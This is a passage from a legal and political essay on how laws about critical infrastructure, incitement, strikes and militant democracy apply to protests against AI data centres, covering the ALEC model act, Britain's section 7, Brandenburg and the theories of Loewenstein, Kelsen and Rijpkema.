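Supporters have a serious argument. White supremacists have attacked electricity substations, and some of the newer bills respond to those attacks. If police catch an intruder before he damages anything, they may be able to charge him only with trespass, even if he was about to cut power to a hospital. A heavier penalty for entry makes sense at a high-voltage site, where simply getting in is dangerous. But it would not cover some of the worst attacks, such as the one on the Metcalf substation in California in 2013, when the attackers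 disabled transformers by shooting at them from outside the fence.

The laws' early record doesn't suggest that prosecutors needed them. According to French, nobody had been convicted under them by April 2023, and police had rarely used them. In September 2019, eleven Greenpeace activists hung from a bridge over the Houston Ship Channel and stopped ship traffic for a day. Prosecutors first charged them under Texas's new felony law, but six months later reduced the charge to the ordinary offence of obstructing a roadway, which carried a maximum sentence of 180 days.

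A felony charge can punish people before any trial, as happened in Louisiana. Bill Quigley, a lawyer for oil pipeline protesters there, told French that police had arrested about 50 of them for misdemeanours, then began arresting people for felonies over the same conduct once the new law took effect in August 2018. Sixteen protesters and a journalist spent nearly three years not knowing whether they would be tried. The journalist, Karen Savage, barely covered the racial justice protests of 2020 because she was afraid of another arrest. The district attorney dropped the charges in July 2021. French relies heavily on the defendants and their lawyers, but the length of the wait and its outcome are not in doubt.

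By September 2026, ICNL had counted 386 state and federal bills since 2017 that restrict protest, 61 of which had become law. One pending federal bill would allow up to 20 years in prison for "disrupting the operation or construction of" a gas pipeline, which could include a pipeline built to fuel a data centre's turbines.

### ALEC's 2026 draft

In June 2026 ALEC posted a much broader draft, the *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*. It begins with a definition of critical infrastructure close to the federal one, but then lists kinds of site that automatically count as critical, and this time data centers are among them. A data center full of advertising servers would get the same protection as one that holds a hospital's records. A state agency could add other kinds of site by rule if it gave its reasons in writing.

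If 20 residents sit down at the gate of a data centre but stay on the public road, the draft's trespass offence doesn't apply because they haven't entered the site, but the sabotage offence might. A person commits sabotage by interfering with "repair, restoration, emergency response, or security operations" while intending to obstruct the site's operation, even if they don't go inside or break anything. If the residents hold up a repair van because they want to stop the site working, a prosecutor could charge them with a higher class of felony than someone who smashes a transformer without that intent.

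If the residents sit a few yards inside the gate, past a warning sign, they commit a misdemeanour. The offence becomes a felony if they cause losses above a figure that each state fills in, have a previous conviction under the act, or commit it "during a declared emergency or disaster". The draft doesn't require the emergency to have anything to do with the site, so residents who sat there during a declared drought to protest about a data centre's water use would face a felony charge.

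Next, one of the residents paints a slogan on the fence. The draft makes it a felony to knowingly deface critical infrastructure property, however little the cleanup costs. The judge has to consider the danger to life and the cost of repair, so the sentence might be light, but the painter would still have a felony conviction. Florida's legislators removed a similar provision from their bill before passing it in 2024. Under the European test, a government would struggle to show that a felony conviction for a washable slogan strikes a fair balance.

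Under the draft, an arsonist at the same data centre would also commit a felony, aggravated if the fire put lives at risk. An arsonist who meant to coerce the government would face the state's terrorism penalty, or 5 to 20 years where the state has none. But arson is already a serious felony in every state, so someone who burned down a data centre could expect a long sentence anyway. The draft therefore increases the painter's legal exposure far more than the arsonist's, although a law meant to protect essential services should do the opposite.

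ALEC promises in the summary that the act will preserve protections for lawful protest, journalism and labour activity, but very little in the operative text does so. One of the opening findings is that legislators should not criminalise peaceful advocacy merely because it happens near critical infrastructure. A finding may influence how a judge reads an unclear clause, but a protester cannot plead it as a defence. A later clause provides that protest does not establish terrorist intent unless the prosecution proves the specific intent and the prohibited conduct, both of which it would have to prove anyway. That clause gives no protection to a person charged with trespass, damage or sabotage.

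The draft protects journalists' "news coverage" only from liability for unknowingly helping someone else commit an offence. It also defines theft to include receiving non-public information about how a site operates, with reason to believe that someone stole it. The suggested maximum sentence is 15 years. A reporter who accepts leaked figures on a data centre's water use could fit that definition, although the First Amendment would give her a strong defence.

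The missing protections may be an accident. The draft's long title mentions exceptions and civil remedies that appear nowhere in the text, and one clause refers to a Section 14 although the draft ends at Section 12. Somebody probably cut several sections and didn't update the rest.

ALEC adopted the act soon afterwards. It lists the act among 74 model policies that its members approved at the July 2026 annual meeting in Orlando and its board then finalised. Members may have fixed the text before approving it, but the approved version's summary is identical to the draft's. A model act has no force until a state passes it, and a state that does could add a real exception for protest in a sentence or two.

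At the same meeting ALEC approved a statement of principles that calls data centres "critical technology infrastructure" and opposes outright bans and moratoria on building them. The zoning vote in Peculiar, Missouri, is the kind of local decision it opposes. If a state followed both policies, residents would face greater legal risk for a sit-in at a data centre's gate, and persuading their town board to oppose the project would achieve less.

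### Section 7 in Britain

In England and Wales, section 7 of the *Public Order Act 2023* makes it a crime to interfere, intentionally or recklessly, with the use or operation of "key national infrastructure". The maximum sentence is 12 months in prison. Defendants have a defence if they can prove a reasonable excuse or if they acted in a trade dispute. The list of protected infrastructure can be expanded, and originally had nine entries covering roads, railways, air transport, harbours, oil, gas, electricity generation and newspaper printing.

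The Home Secretary can add to the list by regulations. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets a minister amend an act of Parliament without a new one. In November 2025 the government proposed using it to add life sciences, which it defined to include drug research, drug manufacturing and any site used for licensed animal experiments. The Commons approved the regulations on 14 January 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *Public Order Act 2023* (2026). The Lords debated them on 4 February, and they came into force on 12 February. Both houses could accept or reject the regulations but not amend them.

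The policing minister, Sarah Jones, gave the government's reasons to a Commons committee in December 2025. She said that protesters were disrupting companies the country would need in another pandemic, and that some companies had told the government they could not always do their work because of the protests (Hansard, *Draft Public Order Act 2023*, 2025). Protecting health is a legitimate aim. In the Lords, the Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, argued that Parliament had deliberately allowed for additions to the list and that the right to protest does not extend to causing serious disruption (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

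The government was much less convincing on necessity. Matt Vickers, the Conservative spokesman, broadly supported the 2023 act, but he asked Jones for examples of protests that the police would have handled differently with the new power. Later an MP asked her again whether any protests fell outside the existing law. She answered that there were some, and that interfering with these sites would now be an offence. Her answer described the new power without giving an example of why it was needed. The government estimated that there would be about 40 charges, but called this figure highly unpredictable.

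The industry has made a better case than the minister did. Magee and Newbrook (2026), in *Life sciences designated key national infrastructure in England and Wales*, write for Understanding Animal Research, a group that defends the use of animals in science. They cite an attempted arson and campaigns of fake reviews, but arson was already a crime and, by their own account, another law made fake reviews illegal in 2025. Their best point is that organisers can send a different person with a clean record to block a site each day, so that each one gets a trivial penalty while the site faces a continuous blockade. A higher maximum sentence is a reasonable answer, though a court order against the blockade might work as well.

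Many MPs objected to calling these sites infrastructure. One Labour member said the country would not grind to a halt if protesters occasionally stopped MBR Acres, which breeds beagles for laboratories, from delivering its dogs. Others complained that the police already had powers against trespass, harassment and obstruction of the highway, and that a change of this size deserved a debate in the full House of Commons. Magee and Newbrook reply that Parliament voted three times, by roughly three to one in the Commons and five to one in the Lords.

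Bates Wells, a law firm acting for opponents of the regulations, complains that nobody has defined "interference", but Jones told the committee that a person interferes with infrastructure by preventing or significantly delaying its use "to any extent" for its intended purposes. The problem with this definition is its breadth, since even a ten-minute blockade prevents a site from being used to some extent. *Written Evidence Submitted by the Network for Police Monitoring Lawyers Group*, given to a parliamentary committee, argues that even lawyers can hardly think of a protest activity that carries no risk of arrest. This is an exaggeration by lawyers who defend protesters, but someone planning a demonstration at a laboratory gate would find it hard to know what the law allows.

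Police began using the extended offence quickly. According to Bates Wells, they had arrested two protesters under it outside MBR Acres by the time opponents filed their court challenge. On 10 March, when the offence had been in force for nearly a month, Jones told an MP that national guidance for police commanders would come shortly (Parallel Parliament, *Public Order Offences*, 2026).

The High Court has allowed two challenges to go to a full hearing. The charity Animal Aid argues that Parliament meant the list to cover only infrastructure essential to national life, and that the government talked to the industry but not to animal rights groups before making the regulations (Landmark Chambers, *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*). Lawyers for Animals and a campaigner, Sole Iriart, argue that the decision was outside the minister's powers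 and irrational. The court called their claim "arguable and, in any event, a matter of public interest", Bates Wells reports.

Judges have struck down protest regulations before. In 2025, the Court of Appeal agreed that an earlier Home Secretary had exceeded her power to define "serious disruption" by including anything "more than minor" (New Law Journal, 2025). The new claimants have a harder case, because "infrastructure" is vaguer than "serious" and might well include a vaccine factory.

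Data centres are not on the section 7 list, and there appears to be no public proposal to add them. CMS's *Data Centres officially designated as "Critical National Infrastructure"* describes their status as critical national infrastructure, but that status is separate from section 7 and creates no offence. Adding them to the list would require only another set of regulations, and ministers could reuse most of the arguments they made about laboratories. The most effective objection to the life sciences regulations would also be weaker, because a data centre is infrastructure in any ordinary sense of the word.

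Section 7 may already cover some data centre protests. It protects A and B roads, so people who block one outside a data centre could be committing the offence. John McDonnell, whose constituency includes Heathrow, told the committee that villagers who sit down in the roads near the airport, as they have for decades, now risk a year in prison. If ministers add data centres, they could limit the damage by listing only those that a named public service depends on and punishing only interference that puts the service at risk.

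### What strike law does differently

During the committee debate, a Labour MP asked whether staff who went on strike outside a laboratory could go to prison under section 7. Jones assured her that they could not, because the act gives a defence to people in a trade dispute. In British law, that broadly means a dispute with an employer over pay, conditions or jobs. The defence would therefore protect technicians who picketed a data centre over pay, but it might not protect them if they picketed because they objected to its military customers.

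Governments have dealt with dangerous strikes for far longer than with protests about AI, and they have learned to limit dangerous stoppages without banning the union. The most developed rules come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all have votes. Its Committee on Freedom of Association, which hears complaints against governments, accepts that a state may restrict or prohibit strikes in essential services. It defines these as services whose interruption would endanger the life, personal safety or health of some or all of the population.

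The committee's test is much narrower than the American definition of critical infrastructure, which also includes harm to the economy. The committee regards hospitals, electricity, water, telephone services and air traffic control as essential, but not banks, ports or even the computer services that a government uses to collect taxes. Under this test, a data centre used to dispatch ambulances would qualify, but most others would not. The committee accepts that a service can become essential if a strike lasts long enough to put people in danger.

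A government can often avoid a complete ban on strikes by requiring a minimum service, in which enough staff keep working to meet people's basic needs. The committee expects unions and employers to help set the minimum, and an independent body to settle any disagreement. If the minimum is too high, the strike has no effect and the workers' right to strike exists only formally.

Better backups leave more workers free to strike, because fewer are needed to maintain a minimum service. The welfare agency's caseworkers can assess only a fifth of its claims by hand. If no more than a fifth of claims are urgent, the caseworkers can handle all of those, and every technician can strike. If the agency has dismissed its caseworkers, it needs some technicians to keep the system running for urgent claims, and those technicians lose the right to strike.

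The ILO committee also expects governments to compensate workers who lose the right to strike by giving them access to conciliation and then to impartial, quick arbitration. Workers should be able to take part at every stage, and the employer should carry out the award promptly. Without these safeguards, an employer could refuse every demand and wait.

Britain's 2023 law on minimum services left out much of this. Ministers set the minimum level for services such as railways and ambulances, and employers could then name the individual workers who had to work. Unions had no real say over the level, employers never used the power, and Parliament repealed the law in December 2025.

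A similar arrangement could work for protests at a data centre that runs a vital service. The organisers, the operator and the police would agree in advance that a blockade may turn away ordinary deliveries for a day but must let through fire engines, repair crews and the staff who keep the cooling running. A judge would settle disputes about who must be let through. Protesters would give up the most disruptive tactics in return for a place within sight of the gate and a public hearing where the operator had to answer their complaints.

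The comparison with strikes is limited because an arbitrator can settle a dispute over terms with a compromise, but campaigners who want no data centre at all can't accept one. A union can also promise that its members will let ambulances through, and can usually make them keep that promise. A loose crowd may be unable to make or keep such a promise, and a clandestine cell would never make it, so the state would still need the law of arson for the people most likely to cause a disaster.

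## Advocacy, incitement and the probability of harm

Arson law punishes people who set fires. A government that fears sabotage may also want to punish people who call for arson, or who criticise data centres so fiercely that someone might eventually commit it. Any harm from such speech depends on what a listener later decides to do, so a state that wants to limit advocacy has to specify how likely and how imminent the harm must be.

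American judges have argued at length about when advocacy can be punished, mostly in cases about the Communist Party. In 1951 they allowed prison sentences for teaching revolution. In 1969 they protected a Ku Klux Klan leader who spoke of revenge in front of armed men.

### The Smith Act and the Communist Party

The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to advocate or teach the violent overthrow of any government in the United States, to organise a group that did so, or to belong to one knowing its purpose. The maximum sentence was ten years. In 1948 a grand jury indicted the leaders of the Communist Party, and after a nine-month trial in New York a jury convicted eleven of them.

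Prosecutors accused the defendants in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) of conspiring to organise a party that would teach the need for revolution, but not of sabotage or of attempting a revolution. Justice William Douglas pointed out in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision that the teaching came mainly from four books, including the *Communist Manifesto*, that libraries could lawfully keep on their shelves.

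At the time, the government could punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger", a phrase Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes introduced in 1919. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that the danger had to be close because, if there is time to answer a bad argument, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". This was a problem for the prosecutors, because the jury had found only that the leaders meant to act as soon as circumstances allowed, which might be decades away.

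In *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950), the Second Circuit judge Learned Hand said that courts should weigh "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" against the loss of free speech needed to avoid it. A distant danger could therefore count as present if it was grave and probable enough. To show that the danger from the Communist Party was probable, Hand cited its discipline, its thousands of members and the international situation in the summer of 1948, when the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin and he thought that any border incident might start a war.

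The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the six, adopted Hand's formula. He said the government did not have to show that a revolution would probably succeed, because even a doomed attempt does serious damage. It does, but far less than the loss of the whole constitutional order. Vinson relied on that larger harm without requiring prosecutors to show that it was likely.

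Justice Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but wouldn't use the test. He wrote that judges would have to predict the success of Soviet propaganda and the decay of their own government, and that their answers would only reflect their politics. He preferred the law of conspiracy, which treats the agreement itself as the crime. Douglas thought that evidence could settle how dangerous the party was, but complained that the prosecutors had not shown at trial how far Communists had got into the police, the power plants and the munitions works.

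The government then prosecuted the party's second rank of leaders and, according to Murphy's *Yates v. United States*, won convictions in every conspiracy case that came to trial between 1951 and 1956.

### Hand's formula in numbers

Hand's formula is a comparison of costs. Let *G* be the gravity of the harm, *p* the probability that the speech leads to it, and *C* the cost of suppressing the speech. A court may allow suppression if

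*p* × *G* > *C*

Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a group's leaflets will lead somebody to cause an AI outage costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that silencing the group would do its members and the public harm equivalent to $20 million, although nobody could really put a price on this. The group keeps its freedom because the expected loss from its leaflets is smaller than the harm from silencing it.

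Now an official says that the outage could spread to banks, hospitals and the power grid and cost $10 trillion. The expected loss rises to $100 million, and the court may silence the group even though nobody has learned anything new about the group, its leaflets or its readers.

An official can use this argument against almost any speaker, because however small the probability, some imagined harm is large enough to outweigh the cost of suppression. In this example, any harm above $2 trillion is enough. There is no record of such outages to check the claim against. The probability is just as hard to check, since nobody can tell odds of 1 in 100,000 from odds of 1 in 10 million. At 1 in 10 million, even the $10 trillion outage is an expected loss of only $1 million, which is again too small to justify suppressing the group.

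An imagined catastrophe can also count against restriction. Some campaigners believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. If there is even a small chance that they are right and that people will listen, the expected harm from silencing them is enormous. The same reasoning could justify silencing the companies that promote the technology. With a catastrophe on each side, the result depends on which guess the judge finds more believable, as Jackson worried it would.

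Officials may also count the whole danger as the benefit of suppression, even when suppression would remove only part of it. If silencing the group cut the risk by a tenth, the benefit would be $10 million, which is less than the cost. Hand's wording is stricter, because he allowed only as much suppression "as is necessary to avoid the danger". Suppression wouldn't meet that condition if the government could avoid the danger with a second data centre.

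Hand had a good argument for the formula. If two harms are equally probable, he wrote, it is irrational to prevent the one due tomorrow and ignore the one due later, unless we don't care about the people who come after us. On his account, how soon a harm would come matters only because delay gives others time to change the listeners' minds.

The argument is strongest for harms that are rare and irreversible. A society can usually correct its rules after something goes wrong, but this doesn't work if the first disaster is permanent. A rule that protects speech until disaster is likely may allow restrictions only when it is too late to prevent the disaster. Engineers design dams to withstand floods expected once in thousands of years, and most people consider this prudent.

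This defence works well for speech that gives people a new capability. If someone publishes working instructions for disabling a national power grid, most readers will do nothing, but it takes only one to cause the harm, and no counter-argument will stop the instructions from working. Experts can also test the instructions, so the estimate of danger rests on some evidence. Douglas drew a similar line in his dissent, where he said he would have had no doubt about punishing people who taught the techniques of sabotage.

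The defence is much weaker for persuasion. A leaflet against data centres doesn't give anyone a new way to destroy one, and other people can answer it for as long as it circulates. Hand admitted that "all prophecy is a guess" and that guesses about the more distant future are less reliable. Judges who use his formula should therefore require evidence about the speaker and the audience before they consider how bad the harm might be.

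### Yates, Scales and Noto

The U.S. Supreme Court began to ask for that kind of evidence in 1957, in *Yates v. United States*, which concerned fourteen Communist leaders from the West Coast. The trial judge had let the jury convict them for teaching that revolution was necessary, provided they hoped to bring one about. Justice John Marshall Harlan held that the Smith Act did not prohibit such teaching unless the speakers urged their listeners "to do something, now or in the future", rather than merely to believe something.

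This distinction defeated most of the prosecution's case. In a very long trial record, Harlan found only "a half dozen or so scattered incidents" that might count as the party calling for violent action, and most of them had no connection with the defendants. He ordered the acquittal of five defendants against whom the main evidence was that they had been party members or officers. The government could have retried the other nine, some of whom had links to classes that may have covered sabotage and street fighting. But it could not meet the new standard, and all the charges were eventually dismissed, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts.

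Harlan said he was interpreting the statute, and he did not overrule *Dennis*. A large, cohesive group that was inclined to act could still lose its protection by preparing members for future violence. He also conceded that advocating a doctrine is often hard to distinguish from advocating action. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, said the opinion's "artillery of words" left him confused.

In June 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases about Communist Party membership on the same day. In one, *Scales v. United States*, a narrow majority upheld the conviction of Junius Scales, who had led the party in the Carolinas and had been sentenced to six years in prison. But the majority interpreted the membership offence strictly. Prosecutors had to prove that a defendant was an active member, knew that the party advocated violent overthrow of the government, and personally intended to bring it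 about.

Much of the evidence against Scales came from Ralph Clontz, a law student and FBI informant. Clontz testified that Scales told him the party could never win power by votes and would have to use force, with help from experienced Soviet revolutionaries. Another witness described a party school where Scales was a director and an instructor showed students how to kill someone with a pencil. The court said that Marxist textbooks, secret meetings and sympathy for the Soviet Union could not have proved the case by themselves.

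The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of John Noto, a Communist Party official in western New York, in *Noto v. United States* (1961), where the evidence was weaker. Noto had helped to place party members in important industries. An informer heard him advise Communists to find out which department a factory depended on and, if possible, get a job there. The court accepted that the party's leaders might have been making future sabotage easier. But prosecutors had not shown that the leaders were already advocating sabotage, and an intention to advocate it later was not enough.

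*Noto* would protect a campaign group that encouraged its members to take jobs in data centres, unless it also told them to damage something. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the court considered the separate question of whether the government may keep such people out of sensitive jobs.

The two rulings of 1961 are hard to reconcile. Both concerned the same party in overlapping years, but prosecutors had proved in one trial that it advocated violence and failed to prove it in the other. The court answered that judges must decide each case on its own evidence. Justice Hugo Black, who wanted to protect all such speech, objected that this made people's liberty depend on how well the government's informers did their work.

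### Brandenburg's test

The modern U.S. rule on incitement comes from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally on a farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said that if the government kept suppressing white people, there might have to be some "revengeance", and he announced a march on Congress. Only the participants and the news crew were present.

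An Ohio court convicted Clarence Brandenburg under a 1919 law against advocating crime, violence or sabotage as a means of political or industrial reform. It fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is "likely" to produce it.

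Under *Yates*, the test was whether the speaker was calling for action. After *Brandenburg*, the action also had to be imminent, so preparing people for violence at some distant date no longer seemed to be enough to convict. The justices did not acknowledge a change and said in a footnote that *Dennis* had rested on the same principle. That is hard to reconcile with Vinson's statement in *Dennis* that the government need not wait for a revolt to be near.

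The *Brandenburg* test doesn't consider how serious the threatened harm is. Under Hand's formula, an official could make up for weak evidence by describing a worse disaster, but *Brandenburg* requires the same proof of incitement for a $10 trillion outage as for a broken window. As a result, a speech with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within the hour would probably be protected, because 1 percent isn't "likely".

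### Four statements about data centres

Suppose a campaigner tells a rally that Congress should close every AI data centre in the country by Friday. *Brandenburg* protects this speech completely, no matter how dangerous such a sudden closure would be, because passing a law is not lawless action. Even Judge Learned Hand, who upheld the convictions in *Dennis*, said that the First Amendment protects calls for any constitutional change, "however revolutionary".

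An online post saying "I hope they all burn" is also protected, because it expresses a wish and doesn't direct anyone to do anything. The police may still read and record the post, but a court could not convict the writer of incitement. That could change if the writer sent it to friends waiting outside a particular site with petrol. A serious threat against a particular employee would come under different rules, which apply even if violence isn't imminent.

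**A defence of sabotage in the abstract.** An essayist argues that destroying an AI system can be morally right if it prevents a greater harm. The Ohio law, which punished people for teaching the "propriety" of sabotage, would have covered this essay, but the court struck that law down. The essay would remain protected even if it ended by urging readers to act someday.

Two hundred angry people, some with bolt cutters, are standing at the entrance to a data centre. A speaker points to the substation and shouts, "Cut the fence and smash it now." The state can punish this speaker, even if the police stop the crowd in time. If the speaker had shouted the same words to a dozen residents who laughed and went home, the prosecution would struggle to show that a crime had been likely.

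A harder case is an anonymous manifesto that urges readers to burn substations and reaches a clandestine cell six months later. *Brandenburg* probably protects the manifesto's author, which is a real drawback of the rule. But the police can arrest the cell's members for conspiracy once they agree to burn a particular substation and begin to prepare, without waiting until they are about to attack. This largely answers Vinson's fear that the government would have to stand by until a revolt was about to start.

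### Responsibility for a group's violence

A company might also try to silence a movement by suing all its members for what a few of them did. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants, and some people used violence or threats to enforce it. The merchants sued. After an eight-month trial, a judge held 130 defendants jointly liable for all the losses from the boycott, including losses caused by people peacefully shopping elsewhere.

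In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that judgment. It held that merchants could recover only the losses that unlawful acts had caused. Members were not liable for belonging to the group unless the group itself had unlawful goals and they specifically intended to further them. The court also protected a speech in which the organiser Charles Evers talked of breaking the necks of people who defied the boycott, partly because no violence followed soon afterwards.

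Suppose a campaign with 500 members delays a data centre and costs the developer $40 million, of which $38 million results from the town council refusing a permit and $2 million from three members smashing a transformer. Under *Claiborne*, the developer can recover the $2 million from those three members, and from any leader who "authorized, directed, or ratified" what they did. It can't recover the $38 million from anyone, because asking a council to refuse a permit is lawful.

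American law is much harsher on people who help foreign groups that the government has listed as terrorist. A 1996 law makes it a crime to knowingly give such a group "material support", which includes training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. The Secretary of State listed the Kurdistan Workers' Party in 1997. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American charity, wanted to teach the party how to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three (SCOTUSblog, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*) that the government could forbid even this.

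The majority reasoned that peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have punished such speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would assist terrorist acts. Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations* explains that the ban applies only to speech made to a listed group, under its direction or in coordination with it. People may still praise the group independently, and the court did not suggest that Congress could impose the same ban for domestic organisations.

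If the Secretary of State listed a foreign cell that sabotages data centres, an American could go to prison for teaching its members to lobby parliament instead. Prosecutors would not have to show that the lessons made an attack more likely, because the Secretary would already have found the cell dangerous when listing it. A blogger who praised the cell's fires without contacting its members could not be imprisoned for that praise.

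### A European standard

European governments can punish some of the speech that *Brandenburg* protects. The European Union's 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires member states to criminalise public messages that advocate terrorist offences, directly or indirectly, "such as by the glorification of terrorist acts". The speaker must intend to incite an offence, and the message must cause a danger that somebody may commit one. The offence doesn't have to be imminent or likely.

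The campaigner who wants a legal ban would be as safe in Europe as in America. The essayist would probably be safe too, because the directive, according to its preamble, does not cover radical and controversial views in public debate. Someone who celebrated a recent arson at a data centre and hoped to inspire another would be at greater risk of punishment. In a similar case, *Leroy v. France* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a €1,500 fine for a cartoonist whose drawing celebrating the attacks of 11 September 2001 appeared in a Basque newspaper two days later. The judges considered the timing and the region's history of violence, but did not ask for evidence that an attack was imminent.

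The European rule can reach a propagandist who inspires attacks but carefully avoids calling for immediate ones. But "a danger" is nearly as elastic as Hand's improbability, and a state's reliance on AI can stretch it further. Under the directive, destroying infrastructure, including an information system, can be terrorism if it is likely to endanger life or cause major economic loss, and if the attacker means to coerce a government or seriously intimidate the public. The more a state relies on a data centre, the more likely it is that burning it down would meet the harm requirement. Somebody who praises such a fire could then face a terrorism charge for words that would have been lawful when the state relied on the data centre less.

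## Militant democracy and what it protects

Incitement laws punish people who want somebody to commit a crime. Militant democracy also covers people who intend to stay within the law. A party could campaign peacefully, win an election and then use its majority to cancel the next one. According to the doctrine, a democracy may stop such a party before it wins, by banning it or limiting what its members can do in politics.

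Militant democracy is the most developed argument for restricting lawful politics, so a government that wanted to restrict opponents of AI would probably try to use it. Whether it could do so depends on what the doctrine protects, which theorists have disagreed about since the 1930s.

### Loewenstein and the fascist technique

Karl Loewenstein, a German legal scholar who moved to the United States after the Nazis took power, gave the doctrine its name. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he argued that fascism was a technique for gaining power, with hardly any ideas behind it. Fascist parties used free speech, public meetings and seats in parliament to discredit democratic government and stop it working. They kept uniformed private armies to frighten people, but otherwise took care to look law-abiding. Democrats tolerated this because they thought a democracy had to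 treat every party alike. Germany banned political uniforms in public for less than two months in 1932, and Hitler became chancellor by legal means in January 1933.

Loewenstein concluded that democracies were under siege and could temporarily suspend fundamental rights to save them. He knew that banning a movement rarely eliminates its ideas, as Germany had found when it outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890. But he argued that fascism was an exception because it had no ideas that could survive a ban. This is unconvincing about fascism, and would be even less convincing about people who oppose AI because they fear for their jobs or their lives. By his own reasoning, a ban would at most slow them down.

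In the second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), Loewenstein sorted Europe's anti-fascist laws into 14 groups. They included bans on parties and private armies, limits on insulting democratic institutions, checks on the loyalty of civil servants, and a political police. He thought ordinary criminal law was enough to deal with open revolt, because a determined government with a loyal army could always put it down. On this view, ordinary criminal law is also enough to deal with someone who burns down a data centre. The new laws were meant for opponents who acted within existing law.

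His best example was Finland, which stayed a democracy. It passed a law against subversive parties in 1930, with the Communists in mind, and then used its new powers against the far-right Lapua movement, which attempted an armed uprising in 1932.

Two of his other examples turned out badly. In Estonia, President Konstantin Päts used emergency powers against a fascist movement in 1934 and then ruled through a single party. Loewenstein called this "the preservation of democracy by undemocratic methods" and expected it to be temporary. Päts never let parties compete freely again, and he was still in power when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940. In Czechoslovakia, a 1933 law let the government dissolve any party that endangered the republic. The main Sudeten German party, led by Konrad Henlein, obeyed the law scrupulously, which Loewenstein counted as a success. But the law had changed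 only the party's public behaviour, not its aims, and in 1938 the party helped Hitler to break up the country.

Loewenstein was much clearer about the threat than about what the state should preserve, so his doctrine could protect almost any government that called itself liberal. He ended by calling for an "authoritarian" democracy in which liberal-minded men would use disciplined authority to protect human dignity and freedom. Nitzschner points out in *Democratising militant democracy?* that in the 1940s Loewenstein even praised autocratic regimes in Latin America for their militancy.

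### Kelsen's refusal

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had already rejected this approach in his 1932 essay "Verteidigung der Demokratie" ("Defence of Democracy"). Baume and Ragazzoni translate its main passages in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (2026). Kelsen admitted that no other form of government defends itself so weakly against its enemies. But he thought that a democracy which holds out against the will of the majority "has stopped being a democracy". He wrote that democrats should stay loyal to their flag even as the ship goes down, and hope that the idea of liberty will rise again. The Nazis persecuted him soon afterwards, but he still held this view in the 1950s.

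Kelsen believed that nobody can prove that one set of political values is the right one. If so, the state has no good reason to silence some values and not others. Majority rule is then the fairest course, because it leaves as few people as possible living under rules they reject. He also expected majorities to compromise with minorities, and thought free argument between them would make compromise easier.

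Baume and Ragazzoni find the last expectation too optimistic, because a majority has little reason to compromise with a religious or linguistic minority that can never win power. Kelsen's theory also has an internal problem. He said a minority must have a full opportunity to become the majority, but a majority that abolishes elections takes that opportunity away from everyone who voted against it and from people who were too young to vote.

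Kelsen would tolerate opinions only if they were expressed peacefully. He conceded that it can be hard to tell spreading an idea from preparing a coup, but said that a democracy has to live with that danger. He would have let the police arrest someone who sabotaged an AI system, but would not have restricted a peaceful campaign against AI.

### Popper and Rawls on tolerance

In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper described the "paradox of tolerance". If a society tolerates even people who want to destroy tolerance, they may succeed. Popper thought it would be very unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though people often quote the paradox as permission to silence them. He wanted to keep the right to use force against movements that refuse to argue and that teach their followers to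 answer arguments with fists or pistols.

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that an intolerant group can't complain if other people refuse to tolerate it, because it would treat them the same way. However, they have a right to suppress the group only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or the institutions of liberty, are in danger.

Rawls expected that most intolerant groups would gradually come to support a just constitution if it protected them. He made an exception for groups that start out very strong or grow very fast. The Nazis, for example, went from 2.6 percent of the German vote in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. Such a group may reach power before tolerance changes its members' minds.

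### Narrower theories

Recent supporters of militant democracy try to say exactly what a state may defend, so that everything else stays open to political argument. The most precise version is by Bastiaan Rijpkema, a Dutch legal philosopher. In his doctoral thesis, *Weerbare democratie* (2015), he builds on a 1936 lecture by the Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh. The argument has three steps:

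1. In a democracy, people make decisions, live with the consequences and can then change their minds.
2. They can revoke any decision except the decision to abolish democracy, because that one removes their means of revoking it.
3. A democracy may therefore prevent that decision, even if a majority wants it.

Rijpkema calls this "democracy as self-correction". It depends on regular free elections in which voters can judge the government, competition between parties that offer real alternatives, and free speech. A state may ban a party only if the party threatens at least one of these.

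Some countries have recovered democracy without a war, as Spain did after General Franco died in 1975, so abolition isn't always permanent. But Spaniards had waited nearly four decades, and the argument is that people in their position cannot vote to shorten the wait.

Rijpkema thinks a government should wait to ban a party until the danger from the party is greater than the damage a ban would do to democracy. Opponents should answer a new party with a handful of members in debate, and a ban that comes during the vote count is probably too late. He would leave the final decision to an independent court, preferably with a right of appeal. The state should also welcome a banned party's former members back into politics and let other parties take up the issues it campaigned on.

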